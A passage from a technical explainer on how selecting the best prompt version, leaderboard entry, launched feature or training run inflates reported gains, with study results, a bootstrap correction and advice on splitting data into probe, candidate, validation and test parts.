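This is the breeder's equation again, with the reliability calculated for versions of an instruction. Accepting a new version only if it measures better than the current one adds further bias when most new versions are harmful. If a version is truly worse by one standard deviation of the measurement error, its measurement is right on average, but when it looks better and the system accepts it, the measurement is too high by an average of 1.53 standard deviations.

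To check the model, Hu and Tang scored every version in some runs on 600 held-out items. They repeatedly split these items, picked each generation's winner on one part and measured its lead again on the other. When they used 16 items for picking, the lead on the other part was only 1 to 51% of the lead on those 16, depending on the task and the language model. Across selection sets of 8 to 256 items, the formula's prediction of this percentage was off by 6 percentage points on average. The prediction used variances from the same data, so this tests the form of the model more than its ability to forecast.

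A harder test used the spread of true gains from separate pilot runs. For versions accepted in the first generation with 16 items, the model implied an average overstatement of 9.0 points, and the observed average was 9.1. Errors were larger in individual settings. For the smaller model on TREC, for example, the implied overstatement was 5.9 points and the observed overstatement was 1.9.

Hu and Tang then ran a pre-registered study with eight runs per setting. The excess in the table is the final instruction's score on the selection set minus its accuracy on 600 held-out items.

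| Model and task | True gain, 16 selection items | Excess, 16 items | True gain, 256 items | Excess, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, TREC | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| 7 billion parameters, TREC | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, GSM8K | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

The final scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. On Banking77 with 16 items, the system recorded a gain of 12.5 points, but accuracy on new items fell slightly. Part of the excess came from reusing the same items in every generation. With 16 items, the excess, measured relative to the starting instruction, averaged 7.6 points over the first three generations and 13.6 points after the tenth.

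The problem also occurs in existing tools. GEPA, a program that improves instructions for language models, showed a validation gain of 38.8 points on TREC with 16 validation items, but the true gain was 19.2 points.

Stricter rules for accepting a new version did not solve the problem. One rule picked the best version on half of the selection set and accepted it only if it also beat the current instruction on the other half. With 16 items, the final result was 1.6 points lower than when simply accepting the best version, a difference within the margin of error.

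Correcting the reported gain worked better than changing the selection. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the latest one on 64 items that the system had never used for selection. For runs with 16 selection items, this removed the average overstatement of 10.8 points and cut the typical (root-mean-square) error of the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. It took 128 extra evaluations, a tenth of what the selection required. But the remaining error is about as large as the average true gain in those runs, so 64 items are too few to measure most gains.

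The same arithmetic applies to training runs, because it depends only on the spread of the true results and the size of the errors. But the figures of 13 to 20 points don't carry over to them. Training a model costs far more than rewriting an instruction, so a team tries fewer candidates, and it usually tests them on more than 16 items. A team that studies each result before deciding what to train next also uses one test set repeatedly, in the same kind of loop but with people writing the proposals.

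### Leaderboards

The top score on a leaderboard is the highest among many models from different developers. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how far the top score exceeds the leading model's true score on each of 14 benchmarks from five families. The estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points, and seven were above 1 point. The two largest came from benchmarks with only 50 tasks.

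On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI systems can fix real software problems, two of 173 entries tied for first place, each solving 79.2% of the 500 tasks. The correction lowers both scores by 0.9 points, to 78.3%. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Thirteen entries scored too close together on the benchmark to determine which was best.

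If all 173 entries were equally good and their errors independent, the formula for the expected maximum would give an overstatement of almost 5 points. The estimate is much lower because the entries differ in ability and attempt the same tasks.

Xu and colleagues estimate the overstatement with a bootstrap:

1. From the N tasks, draw a smaller number m at random, allowing repeats. For 500 tasks, m is 268.
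2. Rank the models by their scores on this sample.
3. Take the winner and subtract its score on all N tasks from its score on the sample.
4. Repeat thousands of times, average the differences and multiply by √(m/N).

An ordinary bootstrap would draw N tasks each time. It can fail when several models are about equally good, because it treats the small differences in their observed scores as real. Drawing fewer tasks makes the sampling error much larger than those differences, and the last step scales the result back to the full number of tasks.

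To test the method, the researchers ranked the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored the winner on the other half. The correction reduced the winner's average error across the 14 benchmarks from 2.38 points to 0.73. It accounts only for chance in which tasks a benchmark contains, not for models that have seen the tasks in training, developers who submit only their best attempt, or variation between repeated answers to the same task.

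A team could apply the same procedure to its own 16 configurations if it has kept the results on every test item for all of them, including the ones it abandoned. A larger test also reduces the overstatement, but halving it takes about four times as many items.

### Adding up a series of improvements

Teams often improve a method in steps, such as a better probe, then a new layer, then a stricter cut-off. They keep each change that raised the score and add up the gains. Technology companies do the same with website features. They show each new feature to a random group of users, launch it if the measured effect is large enough, and estimate a year's progress by summing the measured effects of everything they launched.

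Lee and Shen (2018) studied the bias in the total measured effect of launched features in *Winner's Curse*. Suppose a company tests 100 features, each with a true effect of 1 and a standard error of 1, and launches those that measure above 1.96. About 17 pass, with an average measured effect of 2.5. The company reports a total effect of 42, but the true total is 17. Nearly all the random errors in this sum are positive, so they don't partly cancel as they normally would, and the total error grows in proportion to the number of features launched.

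Lee and Shen proposed an estimator for the total that removes this bias. According to Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, it corrects the sum but not the individual features. The blog post *Use multilevel modeling to correct for the “winner’s curse”*, about Shen's work at Airbnb, instead recommends a multilevel model, which estimates all the effects together and shrinks the noisy ones.

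In *Overcoming the Winner's Curse*, Kessler applied shrinkage to the estimated effects of features that met a standard launch criterion in Amazon's 2023 tests. The corrected total was nearly 60% smaller than the simple sum of the estimates. The correction also raised one product group's share of the total by around 40% and reduced another's by about half. These figures assume that true effects follow a normal distribution.

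For a training project, the equivalent check is to compare the final method with the original on fresh items, instead of adding up the gains from each step. This also captures interactions between the changes, such as a new layer that helps only with the old probe.

### When one set of data serves every step

Regression to the mean in the chosen examples and the selection of the best run can both inflate the same reported gain. Suppose a developer trains 16 models on the chosen 1,000 examples and measures the average gap on 200 of those examples after each run. As in the previous section, training has no real effect but redraws half of the frozen error. The average gap then falls from 2.67 to about 1.60 in every run. If the errors are independent between examples, the standard deviation across runs is about 0.05, so the best of the 16 averages about 1.52. The reported fall is 43%, of which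 regression to the mean accounts for 40 percentage points and the choice of run for 3.

The damage is greater when the developer also uses this measure to choose between probes. Suppose measurement errors are drawn afresh after training. A probe with a reliability of 0.8 whose examples really improve by 20% then shows a fall of 36%, while a probe with a reliability of 0.2 whose examples don't improve at all shows a fall of 80%, so a developer who picks the larger fall picks the worse probe. More test examples would make this mistake more certain, because the bias comes from the measure, not the sample.

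If the candidates include examples the probe was trained on, label mistakes that the probe has memorized add further error. Evaluating the trained model against the same labels hides this error.

### Four separate parts

A developer can keep these steps apart by dividing the data before scoring anything.

| Part | What the developer does with it | What goes wrong if a later step reuses it |
|---|---|---|
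| Probe data | Trains the probes and chooses the layer | The probe has fitted these texts, so their gaps contain extra error |
| Candidate pool | Ranks by gap, chooses 1,000 examples and trains on them | The chosen gaps regress, and the model may have memorized the examples |
| Validation prompts | Chooses among probes, cut-offs and runs | The winner's score is too high |
| Test prompts | Compares the chosen model with the original and with a control trained on random examples | They become validation prompts as soon as the result affects another choice |

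The control needs as many runs as the probe-selected model and the same rule for picking one on the validation prompts.

Related texts should stay in the same part of a split. Hu and Tang split their items by ID number and later found 12 TREC questions that appeared word for word in both parts. Removing them did not change the conclusions, but overlap could be a bigger problem in a pool full of near-duplicates.

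Setting aside 1,800 of the 100,000 candidates for the other parts lowers the average measured gap of the chosen 1,000 by less than 0.01. Text that people have to label or grade is more expensive to set aside. Suppose the developer has the budget for 800 graded prompts, two models disagree on 20% of them, and the 16 runs are equally good. Using all 800 both to choose the run and to report its gain gives a nominal standard error of 1.6 points and overstates the gain by 2.0 points, which the standard error does not reflect. Using 400 to choose the run and the other 400 to report its gain removes the overstatement but raises the standard error to 2.2 points.

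Using fewer prompts to choose a run also makes the choice slightly worse. If the runs' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points, a run picked with 400 prompts is on average 2.8 points better than a typical run, while one picked with 800 is 3.1 points better. Measuring the final gain to within 3 points with 95% confidence would take about 850 test prompts.

A small part of a dataset can provide too little evidence even when it produces many responses. *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026), which is about changing a model's activations and not choosing training data, divided 108 scenarios about harmful use of software tools into four parts: 35 to fit the probes and directions, 16 to choose the layer, 17 to choose the strength of the change and 40 for the final test. It kept related requests and their translations in the same part. The 16 scenarios for choosing the layer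 produced 2,560 responses per model. For one Qwen model, only two of these were unsafe, and both came from the same group of related requests, which is very little evidence for choosing a layer.

Cross-fitting can recover some of the precision lost by splitting the graded prompts in half, without retraining any model. It chooses a run on each half, measures that run's gain on the other half, and averages the two gains. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes a similar cross-validation method for online experiments. The method eliminates the winner's curse but introduces a small bias in the other direction, which is easy to reduce in practice. The average describes the procedure for choosing a run, because the chosen run may differ between the two halves.
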